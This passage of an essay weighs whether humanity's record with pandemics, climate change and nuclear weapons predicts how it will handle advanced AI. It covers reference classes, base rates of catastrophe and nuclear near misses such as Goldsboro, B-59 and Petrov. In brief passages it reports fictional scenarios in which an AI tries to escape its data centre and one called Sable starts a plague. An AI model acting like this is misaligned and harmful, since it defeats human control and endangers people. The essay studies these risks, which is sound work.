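In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Krakovna about the pandemic, made a similar criticism of stories about AI risk. He thought many of them assume "an inattentive humanity" that notices the danger too late or does little about it. One example was a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, an AI tries to escape its data centre, and the public forgets such events as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert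 had objected that people understand oil spills, and that harm from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

Barnett connected the assumption to an older idea of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described a small team in a basement writing a program that could improve itself, leading to an intelligence explosion within weeks or hours. In that scenario, nobody would regulate AI because nobody outside the team would have seen anything worth regulating. Barnett thought the scenario now looked very unlikely. People who have abandoned it need another reason to expect society to stay passive.

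He had three reasons for expecting serious regulation:

1. People think ahead, and they frequently, though not always, rely on well-informed experts.
2. AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives people time to get used to the risks, demonstrate failures and study them.
3. Not dying because of AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

The record contains cases where two of these conditions held and the response was still poor. Climate change came with expert advice and slow, visible warming, but the most powerful people had the least to fear. COVID-19 came after expert warnings and endangered everyone, but it spread in weeks. Neither case refutes Barnett, because he expects all three conditions to hold for AI, but they do show that his argument needs all three. It would be much weaker if AI started to improve much faster, or if those in power came to think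 that they personally would be safe.

Barnett thought that the events of 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI, already counted against the assumption, and he even put odds on American rules about deceptive AI. But he did not expect those rules to be good in every way. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the United States passed in 1998 with strong bipartisan support, as a cautionary example. It made breaking a digital lock illegal even where the copying itself was lawful, and some people argue that this discouraged research on cryptography while doing little to protect copyright. Since he thought substantial regulation was likely anyway, he wanted effective altruists to work on its quality. He acknowledged that aligning AI might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, though he saw no strong evidence of this. His case is therefore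 a good answer to people who expect no response, but less so to people who expect a response that is too weak and too late.

Kraus (2025) made the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, writing that the book "sometimes assumes that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence". In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful rules on AI, and when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thought job losses, scams and attacks could easily alarm people long before AI reached superintelligence. Europe already has its AI Act, so assuming a world without meaningful rules was too pessimistic, although the existing rules may not be enough.

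### Hope and warning from the same history

In *Introduction*, the opening of a book on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, Michael Bess (2022) finds reasons for both hope and pessimism in history, but judges that these challenges "can realistically be surmounted by concerted action". Much of his evidence is about institutions that changed slowly. In 1950 Western Europe was recovering from the latest of many wars. About four decades later, its governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, which bound them so closely that war among them became almost unthinkable. Bess compares such small, deliberate changes to compound interest.

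He also argues that no one has to build a technology just because it is possible. Airlines flew supersonic planes in the 1970s, but today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. That is a weak precedent for restraint with AI, because supersonic planes failed mostly because of their cost, while the financial incentives in AI favor building it.

Bess is much more pessimistic about the hazards themselves. He calls the response to climate change "tragically feckless". Nuclear weapons have stayed unused partly because they need rare materials and large factories that are easy to detect. There have been so many near misses that he thinks "control" is a misleading word for what people have achieved. The 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic weapons and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention were steps in the right direction but fell far short. He writes that keeping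 advanced AI aligned with human interests will be "well-nigh impossible" without fundamental changes in how nations and companies compete. In a later chapter of *Planet in Peril* (2022), he expects arms races to push both to build ever more powerful machines with "only a secondary concern for caution and safety".

His hope and his warning are consistent because they concern different lengths of time. He hopes for what people could build by 2150, the date he sets for a mature system of global government, but he expected AI to become really hard to control in three to five decades. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, as Amodei thinks possible, there is little time for progress to build on itself.

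Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic about AI than Bess, but their 2025 book also cites the avoidance of nuclear war as grounds for hope. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) lists the Cold War and the depletion of the ozone layer as crises that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity dealt with effectively. Johnson's *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026) quotes them crediting the avoidance of nuclear war at least partly to people who understood that the world was heading for destruction and "worked hard to change tracks".

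Elsewhere Yudkowsky and Soares use history as a warning. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, quotes a chapter in which they write that history is full of examples of "catastrophic risk being minimized and ignored", and cite Chernobyl and the *Titanic*. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", and Kraus replied that a claim so sweeping would need a book of its own. But in the same supplement they praise American air safety regulators, who investigate every crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents stay below one per twenty million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies can't yet do the same, because the companies don't understand their systems well enough to trace what went wrong.

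Schubert's distinction explains how they can hold both views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is a warning about what follows from building superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anyone will. So Yudkowsky and Soares call the default outcome lethal but write that "the situation is not hopeless". Yudkowsky has also made predictions. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", and Kraus reports that he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Evidence about how people respond to danger bears directly on those predictions, but has little bearing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it.

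Johnson thinks the nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it seems. He argues that people created treaties, hotlines and satellite monitoring because they had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has produced no comparable images. If he is right, the hard work that Yudkowsky and Soares admire depended on a warning that came before a full-scale nuclear war was possible.

### Who chooses the cases

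Shlegeris's opponent accused him of collecting the worst examples, and lists like the one with the *Titanic* are open to the same objection. People remember the *Titanic* because it sank, and a list of famous disasters makes people look careless whatever share of dangers they handle well.

The optimists' lists have the opposite fault. Adams's examples were famine, nuclear war, running out of oil and American government debt, all forecast disasters that didn't happen. One commenter asked how many of these had ever been real slow-moving disasters, since the media love to announce them. Another noted that Malthus had predicted famine only if the population grew without limit, which it hasn't. A third said the nuclear standoff was hardly a case of foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, because there were several close calls and it ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed. A list of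 failed forecasts also leaves out any disaster that nobody foresaw.

It would be fairer to collect a representative sample of warnings and see how each one turned out, as another commenter on Schubert's post suggested. This would show how often the feared event follows a warning. A commenter on Shlegeris's post proposed starting from everything that could have become a major disaster and judging how carefully people handled it, which could show whether they took sensible precautions even where nothing went wrong.

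Both samples would be hard to score. The commenter who wanted a sample of warnings cited climate change as a disaster that had happened despite warnings, and another reader immediately asked whether the disaster had happened.

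## The case that the record is a poor guide to AI

Even a fair sample of past dangers would help predict how humanity will handle advanced AI only if AI belonged in the same category. Pessimists and optimists disagree about how well institutions handled the earlier dangers, but both treat AI as the next in a series. Others doubt that there is such a series, and think nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics can't provide a sound base rate for AI, however well or badly people handled them.

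### The reference class problem

In the kitchen example, the family's estimate depended on which of the builder's past jobs they counted. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. An event fits many descriptions, and its probability changes with the description. Alan Hájek split the problem into two in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007).

The metaphysical problem is whether the job has a single true probability of running late. Hájek thinks this problem goes away once people accept that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. The chance of delay is 60% given that this is one of the builder's jobs and 20% given that it is one of the builder's kitchens, and both figures are correct. The epistemological problem is which figure the family should use to decide how long to book a hotel for, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

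Forecasters can't always use the narrowest reference class that fits, because narrower classes have fewer members. The narrowest class for a kitchen renovation is that particular kitchen, which has no finished jobs. Forecasters have the same problem with advanced AI, so they have to use a broader class, and AI fits at least four.

| Class | Past cases | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Rival governments race, then agree on partial limits, with near misses along the way |
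| Global pollution | Greenhouse gases, ozone-destroying chemicals | Companies that profit resist limits, and countries wait for each other to act |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, the internet | Use spreads over decades, harms are mostly social, and laws adapt piecemeal |
| Regulated industries | Aviation, medicines, food, mining | Companies cut corners until accidents bring rules, which mostly work and may become too strict |

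Two people could agree on every fact in this history and still make opposite forecasts if one thinks of AI as a weapon and the other as something like electricity.

The computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks and the Industrial Revolution in how it reorganises work, and that it also continues fifty years of progress in computing. He would apply ordinary rules to most AI and reserve measures such as staged release and international coordination for extreme cases. That may be good policy, but it doesn't give forecasters a base rate. They would still have to decide how much weight each comparison deserves, and there are no past cases from which to learn the weights.

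Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on the choice of reference class. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Zachary Freitas-Groff tried many classes and several ways of combining them. His starting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, have made the most developed case for a different reference class. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects on society will take decades. The word doesn't mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too, and *A guide to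 understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Their argument depends on separating three stages, each with its own speed limit. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, and people reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

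Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. Experiences like this make organisations cautious, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration make them more so.

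Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a different record, that of past races between companies. American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers, garment makers and early airlines all skimped on safety because other people paid for the accidents. Regulators then made the companies bear the cost, and the races ended. With these industries as the reference class, we would expect AI companies to behave recklessly for a while and then come under control.

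They give social media as a counterexample themselves. Regulators have been slow to act on it, and its harms are much harder to trace to a product than those of a plane crash. They expect some uses of AI to follow the pattern of transport and others that of social media. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they regard a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intentions as a "speculative" risk. So the regulated industries are a good comparison for the kind of AI they expect, but a much less reassuring one for someone who expects a system that nobody can switch off after its first serious accident.

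#### Do they rely on the record too?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. They had already argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that governments should not act on estimates of that risk. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records or rules, so their forecasts are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude.

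But they also assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow the usual patterns unless there is specific evidence against it. They use a reference class to predict how fast AI will spread while denying that there is one for catastrophe. This is partly reasonable, since economists have studied the spread of many technologies and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. But if AI spreads slowly, people have more time to fix what goes wrong, so confidence about the speed implies some confidence about the risk.

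In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes their claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier defended Soares's argument about warning shots. Narayanan has since said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Advanced AI can by definition do AI research, so the comparison with electricity may stop working at about the point where people most want a forecast.

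### Failing by being too careful

The failures that pessimists cite are usually cases where people did too little. Narayanan and Kapoor think anyone worried about accidents should compare AI with nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no similar race to build reactors, because a country that runs an unsafe reactor mostly harms itself. Nuclear power faced a public backlash in many countries, and Narayanan and Kapoor say people generally think the backlash "severely hobbled its potential".

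If they are right, people handled nuclear power badly by being too cautious, since precautions can be too strict for a danger as well as too lax.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) gives encryption as a second example. In the 1990s the American government argued that encryption would help criminals hide. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that such software should have a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A forecaster who took nuclear power and encryption as typical would worry that governments will hold back useful AI for too long, which is close to the opposite of what Soares predicts.

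Other scholars consider the same nuclear rules a success. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that people who write about domestic AI safety tend to treat nuclear regulation as a model. One rule they want to copy requires developers to show in advance that certain risks will stay below a fixed limit. As with Schubert's dam that never broke, nobody can observe how many accidents the nuclear rules prevented, so we can't settle whether the regulators were prudent or excessive.

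Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience* to strict controls. Resilience means improving society's ability to withstand harm from any source, for example by fixing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It depends on governments being good at ordinary policymaking, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American record on resilience is "underwhelming". So although they reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, they also learn something discouraging from the record.

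### Three cases, not all separate

Even if everyone agreed that people had handled nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics badly, those three failures would not rule out that institutions handle half of all global hazards well. At that rate, three hazards picked at random would all be failures one time in eight, and these three were not picked at random.

Linked cases provide less evidence than independent ones. If a builder's twelve late jobs all fell during one long strike at the tile factory, a customer would learn about one strike, not twelve separate lapses. Governments dealt with nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics in overlapping decades, with many of the same countries in charge and the same rivalries between them. The response to one hazard can also affect another. If countries that turned against nuclear power burned more coal instead, a single decision appears in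 the record twice, as too much caution about reactors and too little about the climate.

### Counting deaths instead

One way to get more cases is to count something that has happened more often. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and worked out what share of the world's population each event had killed. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years, a rate of about 2% a year.

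Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. The worst was the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity by his figures.

Steinhardt estimates that events killing 10% of the world's population happen at a rate of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. No event since 1500 has been that deadly, so he relies on a pattern in the data, in which events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare. His full list goes back to 230 BC and has only two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Two in about 2,250 years is a little under 0.1% a year, less than half his estimate. Old records are poor, though, and he warns that the number of known catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people wrote more of them down.

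The count measures how often disaster struck, but it is a very weak measure of how well people handled the danger. A famine that no ruler could have prevented counts the same as one that a ruler caused. Near misses don't count at all, so the history of nuclear weapons after 1945 contributes nothing. The count does, however, somewhat weaken the claim that things always turn out okay. Makrehchi includes the Columbian Exchange, the mixing of peoples, crops and diseases after 1492, among the great shocks that states and markets absorbed. But two of Steinhardt's eleven events are epidemics in Mexico, in 1519–1520 and 1545–1548, that together killed about 15 million people, and it is hard to say that those people's societies absorbed the shock.

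Steinhardt's forecast for AI is higher than the base rate. He argues that a technology's novelty is no reason to go far above that rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Instead, he looks at what the causes of past catastrophes have in common. Many were organisms that copy themselves and spread among victims who are not adapted to them, or large groups of people working together to gain land or power. AI can copy itself, and developers could train many AI systems to work together, so he adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% chance over 25 years. Two thirds of the 15% total comes from his judgement about AI, and only one third from the count of past catastrophes.

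### What nuclear history is useful for

History can also help people who have given up on base rates. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear past to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for writing in English, then kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history. She left out any that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The works fell into four problem areas:

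- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord, a philosopher, studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind.
- **Security between states.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, no country tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure.
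- **International institutions.** Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, though most also warn that inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium.
- **Safety rules within a country.** Here writers borrow from nuclear and aviation regulators, including their systems for reporting accidents and deciding who pays for them.

Hatz mainly finds that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where nobody can copy the policy. The comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how rivals behave. It makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because leaders once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for such control because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, so rivals will probably find an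 AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage just as unfair. Differences between the two technologies can also be instructive, as when scholars work out why an inspection agency that suits uranium would struggle with software.

Hatz's sample can't show how many scholars find the comparison useful, because people who think it worthless seldom write papers drawing lessons from it. None of these uses of the comparison gives the odds that people will handle AI badly. Several of the works she reviewed include similar warnings that the nuclear case is a sample of one and that nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened. Hatz also noticed that recent work tends to compare AI with later nuclear treaties and regulation, whereas earlier studies focused on the 1940s. She thinks AI may be changing so fast that the best comparison shifts before researchers finish studying it.

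### What is left without comparisons

Refusing every comparison also has drawbacks. Steinhardt points out that people who don't start from past cases tend to rely on stories, most of which are too specific to be probable. He thinks a base rate helps even when the present is very different from the past, because it makes people say exactly what is new. Freitas-Groff's results were also somewhat useful despite their huge range. Most of his reference classes didn't support a better-than-even chance of doom, but he thought they gave a reason for concern about AI that doesn't rest on speculation.

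Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, so people who would rather trust their own judgement face it too. Someone who ignores the record and relies on intuition still has to think of AI as something, perhaps a tool, a weapon or a new species. That choice affects the answer just as much as a reference class would, but nobody else can see it or argue with it. The problem is therefore a good reason to distrust any single number drawn from the record, but not a good reason to prefer intuition.

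Kokotajlo worried about the opposite mistake, presenting an intuition as a base rate. Forecasters use the phrase *outside view* for predicting an event from the frequency of similar events, and there is good evidence that this works. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that people had started using the phrase for almost anything, including a feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and thought that in the rest, people were relying on the method's good reputation. Somebody had told him that because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, people must use the outside view to understand one. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

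Kokotajlo wrote that he still loved reference classes and wanted people to say which method they were using. One reviewer thought the distinction between outside and inside views was too helpful to give up and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his stronger advice.

He also separated reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, "humanity handled nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics badly" is an analogy. It can help people see what to look for in AI, such as companies playing down a danger they profit from. But if someone says the outside view gives a 75% chance of failure, it is fair to ask which cases they counted.

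## Whether nuclear war was avoided by good management or by luck

Rohin Shah suspected that some unidentified filter stops human recklessness from ending in catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are the best place to look for it. When these weapons were new, many people feared that nuclear war would soon follow without a ban or international control. Instead, even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been exceedingly rare (Avey 2023). Either good management or luck could explain this, so the most useful evidence comes from times when something went wrong.

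### The Goldsboro bombs, 1961

At first, American crews kept the uranium or plutonium core of a bomb apart from the explosives around it, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced *sealed-pit* weapons, which kept the core inside and were always ready to use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that safety controls made an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons, were less confident. In a 1959 study, they described safety as a matter of "playing percentages" and warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

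In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two sealed-pit hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a force of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, used a Sandia review and an internal Sandia film to explain what happened to the bomb that came closest to detonating:

1. A pin kept the bomb's generator from working, and the crew could remove it only by pulling a cord from the cockpit. The aircraft twisted so violently as it broke up that the pin came out.
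2. As the bomb fell clear, a cable pulled free and the generator supplied power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch closed and sent the signal to fire.
5. The last switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still on "safe", so there was no nuclear explosion.

The other bomb fell without a working parachute. According to Sandia's findings, included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned the bomb's safety switch to the armed position but also broke electrical contacts that the bomb needed to detonate.

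Experts agree on most of these facts but describe them differently. In the Sandia film, one speaker remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that a single switch prevented a nuclear detonation. According to the film, crews and engineers knew of 30-odd incidents in which the same type of switch had operated by accident. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that the Sandia expert Parker Jones wrote that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. In 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told officials that the United States had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

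Engineers use several safety devices so that one will hold if another fails. If four devices each failed independently one time in a hundred, all four would fail together once in a hundred million times. At Goldsboro the failures weren't independent, because one crash defeated three devices, and the second bomb showed that a crash could also turn the fourth. The safeguards gave real protection, but much less than four independent devices would have.

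The response was slow. The Pentagon kept flying armed bombers around the clock for another seven years and stopped only after further crashes in Spain and Greenland. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in an accident. Senior officials decided that, since there had been no accidental detonation, they could order more studies and improve the weapons gradually. They were judging their handling of the danger by the fact that no disaster had followed.

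### Submarine B-59, October 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. Their captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the submarine, according to the National Security Archive (2012). During the missile crisis that followed, the US Navy planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. Washington sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said they never received it.

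American ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, on 27 October. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team aboard, described the next few hours in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45–50°C, and higher in the engine room, and officers on duty were fainting from bad air. The explosions felt like sledgehammer blows on a metal barrel. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow. After an especially strong explosion, he ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then talked to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and to the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

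Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a different account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), in which B-59 had already surfaced. Savitsky came up to the conning tower, saw searchlights and low-flying aircraft firing near the boat, and thought the Americans were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, and he called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

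In both versions, Savitsky calls for the torpedo and Arkhipov has a part in stopping him. The versions differ on where the crisis happened, what set it off and what ended it. In popular retellings, Arkhipov often casts the deciding vote against a launch, but neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote. Ketov wasn't on B-59, and Orlov didn't witness the exchange on the tower.

Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. He resented the press coverage, which he saw as part of a plot to defame Soviet commanders, and he never described his own role. But he conceded that the captain could have dived by instinct and, once underwater, would have had no reason to doubt that he was under attack. "That is war," he added. Because Arkhipov wanted to protect the navy's reputation, his admission is fairly strong evidence that the danger was real.

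### The false alarm of September 1983

In 1983 the Soviet Union had just added satellites to its missile-warning system to gain perhaps 15 minutes more warning than its ground radars could give. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile from Montana, and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet relations with the United States were very bad.

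Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking satellite warnings at a bunker near Moscow when the system reported five incoming American missiles. His superiors had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five. He also had no confirmation from radar. He reported a false alarm, although he wasn't certain.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a likely explanation of the false alarm. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a low angle, so that a missile's hot exhaust would stand out against the darkness of space. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile field, and high clouds over Montana may then have reflected sunlight that looked like a launch. The Soviet Union appears to have added a satellite with a different viewing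 angle the next year, and engineers later changed the system to filter out such reflections. Petrov believed the official investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat for flawed equipment that the authorities had rushed into service.

Many people credit Petrov with saving the world, but the researcher Pavel Podvig, who admires Petrov's courage, does not. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying that "nobody would've pressed the button". The alert went automatically to higher commands, which had procedures for checking it, and false alarms were fairly common. Soviet leaders would first have had to issue a preliminary order, and would have ordered a launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

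His account makes the incident far less frightening, though it relies on leaders following their procedures during a very tense year. In 2000 he and his colleagues had called the incident "all but disastrous" and thought it unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time.

### The argument for luck

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a consultant on American nuclear war plans. In 1961 he drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs, asking how many people their war plan would kill. They answered 600 million within six months, about a fifth of humanity at the time, not counting any Americans the Soviet Union might kill in return. In *The Doomsday Machine* Ellsberg reported that planners had no way to attack the Soviet Union without also attacking China, and that Eisenhower had secretly allowed commanders in the Pacific to launch nuclear weapons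 if they lost contact with Washington.

Ellsberg's evidence is about how officials handled nuclear weapons. A plan to kill 300 million Chinese people in a war that China might have had no part in was reckless even though nobody carried it out. Planning of this kind continued after he left government. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) recount in *Producing Collapse* that President Obama, listening to officials go through nuclear scenarios, said "Let's stipulate that this is all insane", and then left the plan unchanged.

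Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that experts underrate luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) attributes this to overconfidence about how well nuclear crises can be controlled and failure to learn from past ones. He and Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton, later explained why insiders are poor witnesses. Officials have to describe the weapons system and convince rivals and their own citizens that it works, so admitting a weakness undermines the policy they serve. Admiral Jean Philippon, President de Gaulle's chief military aide, wrote in his memoirs that he never told de Gaulle that a technical failure had caused a bomber to take off with a nuclear weapon. If aides kept such things from presidents, historians probably don't know about all the near misses.

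Others agree with Pelopidas. A report he co-wrote for Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying their instructions. Weiner (2023) criticised the usual assumption that deterrence fails "safe" because cooler heads and technical safeguards will always be there in the end. General George Butler, who took over US Strategic Air Command in 1991 and ran its bombers and missiles, had more reason than most people to credit skill. He attributed the world's survival to skill, luck and divine intervention, "and I suspect the latter in greatest proportion" (quoted by Russia Matters).

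The most systematic argument comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested two theories of accidents against American military records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Researchers at Berkeley had studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow believed that some systems will have what he called *normal accidents* sooner or later, however careful people are, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and too fast for anyone to step in.

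Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in American nuclear forces, which had looked like a good example of high reliability because there was no accidental nuclear war on record. One night in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

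Some safety measures created dangers. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was there to watch an early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell whether the radar had broken down or been destroyed. If the bomber had hit the radar, or its bombs had exploded nearby, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

### The argument for management

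In *“On the Brink”—Really?*, Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 supposed nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been responsible and prudent, and that none of the technical incidents had come very close to catastrophe. Podvig's account of the 1983 false alarm supports him, because the alarm would have had to pass several more stages before anyone launched a missile.

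The historian Francis Gavin thinks the same about the wider history. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he pointed out that eight more countries had built the bomb since 1945 and that there had been countless crises, some of them wars involving nuclear-armed states, without anyone using it. He suggested that the world had arguably not faced a real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questioned how serious the danger had been even then, suggesting that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic when he put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even".

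If the real risk of nuclear war was small, avoiding it took less luck. But Sinick counted the leaders' behaviour against them even in that case, and Kennedy went ahead with a confrontation that he thought had at least a one in three chance of ending in war.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Mian and Pelopidas note that in the early 1960s the best-known designers of nuclear war games couldn't get their players to start a nuclear war. They take this as a sign that strategists failed to imagine how one could begin. An optimist could say that players who understood the stakes found ways to avoid one, as real leaders did.

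Tertrais and Ellsberg disagree less than they seem to, because Tertrais mostly studied how people behaved in a crisis, while Ellsberg described the plans and weapons they had to work with. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could both be cautious even though their organisations had already sent out submarines that carried nuclear torpedoes and could not be reliably contacted. Careful executives or officials could similarly find in an AI emergency that earlier choices have left them with few safe options.

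One way to separate luck from management is to ask whether the thing that prevented a disaster was there for that purpose. By this test, the false alarm of 1983 is mostly management, because Petrov had learned in training what a real attack would look like, and commanders above him had their own checks. Goldsboro is in between, because engineers had designed the last switch to prevent such an explosion, but the switch had a poor record. B-59 is mostly luck if Ketov is right about the blocked stairway. Arkhipov's presence was less of an accident, since Orlov remembered other officers from brigade headquarters travelling on the submarines too.

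### Slower efforts to reduce the danger

Governments have also had eight decades to reduce the danger deliberately. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international body that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and be the only one allowed to do dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned first.

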